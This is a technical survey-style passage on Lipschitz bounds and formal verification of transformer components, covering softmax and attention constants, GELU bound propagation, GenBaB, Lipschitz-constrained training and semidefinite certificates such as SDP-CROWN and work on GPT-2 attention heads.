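An attention head computes a score s_j for each token j, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Softmax does the middle step:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

Softmax is the gradient of the convex function log Σe^{s_l}, so it is monotone in the vector sense, meaning that Δa·Δs ≥ 0 for any two score vectors. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, correcting an earlier paper that gave 1. Ataei proves a bound that is useful when working with score ranges. The absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the range of the changes in the scores, and the constant 1/2 can't be lowered.

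For the gradient of a convex function, these two facts together imply

$$\Delta a^\top\left(\tfrac12\Delta s-\Delta a\right)\ge0$$

This is the constraint for a neuron with slopes in [0, 1/2], applied to a whole vector, so each softmax needs one multiplier instead of one per entry. Softmax requires no shift and fits quadratic-constraint analysis better than GELU does.

The difficulty in attention is again a product. In dot-product attention, the score of token j is an inner product between a query, computed from the token being updated, and a key, computed from token j. Kim and co-authors proved in 2021 that this operation isn't globally Lipschitz, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A small example shows why. Take two one-dimensional tokens x and y, and let every weight matrix be 1. At x = 0 both scores of the first token are zero, so its output is y/2. The derivative of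 that output with respect to x is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{y^2}{4}$$

which is 25.5 at y = 10 and has no upper limit. A small change in x changes the weights, and the weights decide how much of a distant token to include.

Bounds for limited inputs do exist. The survey lists three, and the most recent, by Yudin and co-authors (2025), is

$$\|W_V\|\left(\|P\|+2\|x\|^2\|A\|\max_i\|J_i\|\right)$$

Here x is the matrix of tokens, P the matrix of attention weights, A = W_QW_Kᵀ/√d_K, d_K the key dimension, and J_i the softmax Jacobian for row i. In the two-token example with y = 10, the bound is about 101, four times the true value. The bound is small when each row of weights concentrates on one token, because J_i is then close to zero.

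Ataei shows that some looseness in attention bounds is unavoidable. Computing a head's worst-case output is NP-hard when two tokens vary in boxes and one of them supplies the query, even if the vectors being averaged are fixed. If the score between the tokens can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. With a fixed query, computing the exact worst case takes a median of 0.13 seconds per GPT-2 head.

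### Bound propagation for GELU networks

Verifiers that handle GELU in practice mostly use linear bounds instead of quadratic constraints. Linear bound propagation encloses each activation between two straight lines over its known input range, then passes the lines backwards through the network to bound the output. It doesn't use monotonicity, so GELU's dip needs no special treatment.

The lines can be loose when the range is wide. Over [-3, 3], the upper line is the chord from the envelope table, which is 1.496 above GELU at zero. Splitting the range at zero and giving each half its own line reduces the largest gap to 0.169. Branch and bound applies this idea across a network. It splits a neuron's range, bounds each half separately, and repeats until it has proved every part or run out of time.

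*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method for activations other than ReLU. ReLU has a natural splitting point at zero, but for other functions GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. This computation took 82 seconds for GELU. GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the improvement from each split, using linear bounds saved from the first pass.

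The tests used CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They left out images that basic bound propagation could verify and images for which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining images each method verified within 300 seconds. The vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat them as tokens, use ReLU.

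| Network | Activation | Images | Without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100 | GELU | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| 4 layers of 200 | GELU | 100 | 33 | 65 |
| 4 layers of 500 | GELU | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | ReLU | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | ReLU | 69 | 7 | 56 |

The GELU results worsen quickly as width grows, and 500 neurons per layer is small next to the 3,072 in each feed-forward block of GPT-2 small. At 500 neurons per layer, a simpler version that always splits in the middle also verified 39 images, so the improved choice of neurons and splitting points made no difference. The transformer tests show that the method can handle softmax, division and products, but no test combined these operations with GELU.

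GenBaB can also split the inputs of a product, which a gated unit would need. Shi and colleagues didn't test it on SwiGLU or GEGLU. The closest tests are on LSTMs, older sequence models that multiply signals by sigmoid gates. On an LSTM with 64 hidden neurons, GenBaB verified 14 of 100 images, compared with 9 without splitting.

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international verification competition in 2023 and 2024. Kern and colleagues also certify neuron ranges for GELU networks, with fully connected and convolutional layers but not attention. They prove that polynomials approximate GELU networks with an asymptotically smaller error than they do ReLU networks, so GELU's smoothness is an advantage in encrypted computation.

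### Transformers trained under a Lipschitz limit

Training can also keep the Lipschitz constant small. Newhouse and colleagues limit the largest singular value of every weight matrix throughout training, and build on earlier work that changes the skip connections and attention so that each part has a finite constant. They then bound the network's constant by adding and multiplying the constants of its parts. They measure lengths by root mean square, so their bounds aren't directly comparable with Euclidean ones when the input and output dimensions differ.

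A product bound like this ignores the sign of the slopes, so dividing GELU by 1.129 is enough. *CertViT* (2023), a method for certifying pre-trained vision transformers, takes GELU's Lipschitz constant as 1.12, a value read from a plot. That is below the true maximum slope, so a product over twelve feed-forward layers is about 9% too low. The final certificate may still be correct, since product bounds are usually loose, but the proof no longer supports it.

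A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare text. At 145 million parameters, a model with a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. GELU's slope accounts for almost none of this, since twelve GELU layers not divided by their maximum slope would multiply the bound by only 4.3.

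The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is also far from the model's observed behaviour. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the constrained model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. The constrained model trained without layer normalisation, so the constraints had a practical benefit even though the certificate is useless. Newhouse and colleagues mention LipSDP as a way to tighten such bounds, but used the simple product method.

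### Semidefinite bounds at larger scale

LipSDP is too computationally demanding for networks of that size, and according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), even the faster variants scale much worse than the product bound. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds semidefinite information to bound propagation.

Their method addresses changes to the input of limited Euclidean length. Ordinary bound propagation encloses a ball of radius ρ in a box, whose corners are √n times farther from the centre in n dimensions. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope g of the linear bound and recomputes its constant term directly for the ball. For a ReLU layer with output weights c and a ball centred at zero, the result is

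$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ge g^\top x-\rho\,\|\min(c-g,\,g,\,0)\|_2$$

where the minimum is taken entry by entry. The box gives a similar formula with the sum of absolute values in place of the Euclidean length, which can be larger by a factor of √n. The new constant needs only one extra parameter per layer.

The largest network tested with SDP-CROWN is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. For image changes of length 8/255, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images, taking an average of 73 seconds each. Attacks showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%. The bound-propagation verifier α-CROWN verified 2.5%, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants verified 47.5%, and LipSDP was too slow to run. On the smallest network, which has only fully connected layers, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% and a slower full semidefinite program verified 53%. Chiu and colleagues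 retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which helps the Lipschitz-based methods.

SDP-CROWN covers only ReLU. The proof splits each input into a positive part u and a negative part v with uv = 0, and GELU has no such exact split. A crude extension is possible, because GELU is never above ReLU and at most 0.170 below it:

$$c^\top\mathrm{GELU}(x)\ge c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.170\sum_i\max(c_i,0)$$

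Any ReLU bound then gives a GELU bound, but the correction doesn't shrink with ρ and grows with width. For 1,000 neurons with equal positive weights and ‖c‖ = 1, the correction is 5.4. The resulting bound would help only if the neurons' inputs were much larger than 0.17. A proper extension would need constraints like the earlier ones for GELU's values, with a bounded product uv.

No published certificate based on quadratic constraints appears to cover a complete transformer, or even one complete block with GELU. The closest is Ataei's work on single attention heads of GPT-2 small, which leaves out the feed-forward parts. It puts the token changes, the attention weights and all their products in one matrix that must be positive semidefinite. This is the dual form of the S-procedure. A separate convex constraint represents the exponential in softmax.

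As the allowed change in the tokens shrinks, the error of this bound falls quadratically, while the error of a simpler certificate that bounds the weights and the averaged vectors separately falls only linearly. On every head of GPT-2 small, the semidefinite certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Bound propagation is looser because it adds up a separate worst case for each operation, although one input usually can't produce all of them.

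Solve time grows quickly with the number of tokens. Each head uses only a 192-dimensional projection of each 768-dimensional token, and Ataei uses this to shrink the matrix without loss. With 5 tokens, the matrix still has about 965 rows and takes a median of 22 seconds to solve. With 13 tokens, it has about 2,509 rows and takes 382 seconds.

Solver error also matters at this scale. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, 230 of 60,154 cases had a solver bound lower than a value the problem could reach, which would have made those certificates false. Ataei therefore recomputes a safe bound from the solver's multipliers and adds an allowance for rounding.

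The GELU feed-forward part is more manageable than attention. For GPT-2 small, the matrix inequality with a skip connection would have 3,840 rows, about one and a half times as many as the largest attention problem. The feed-forward part acts on each token separately, so the inequality doesn't grow with the length of the text. If all the neurons share one multiplier, finding the bound is a search over a single number and needs no semidefinite solver.
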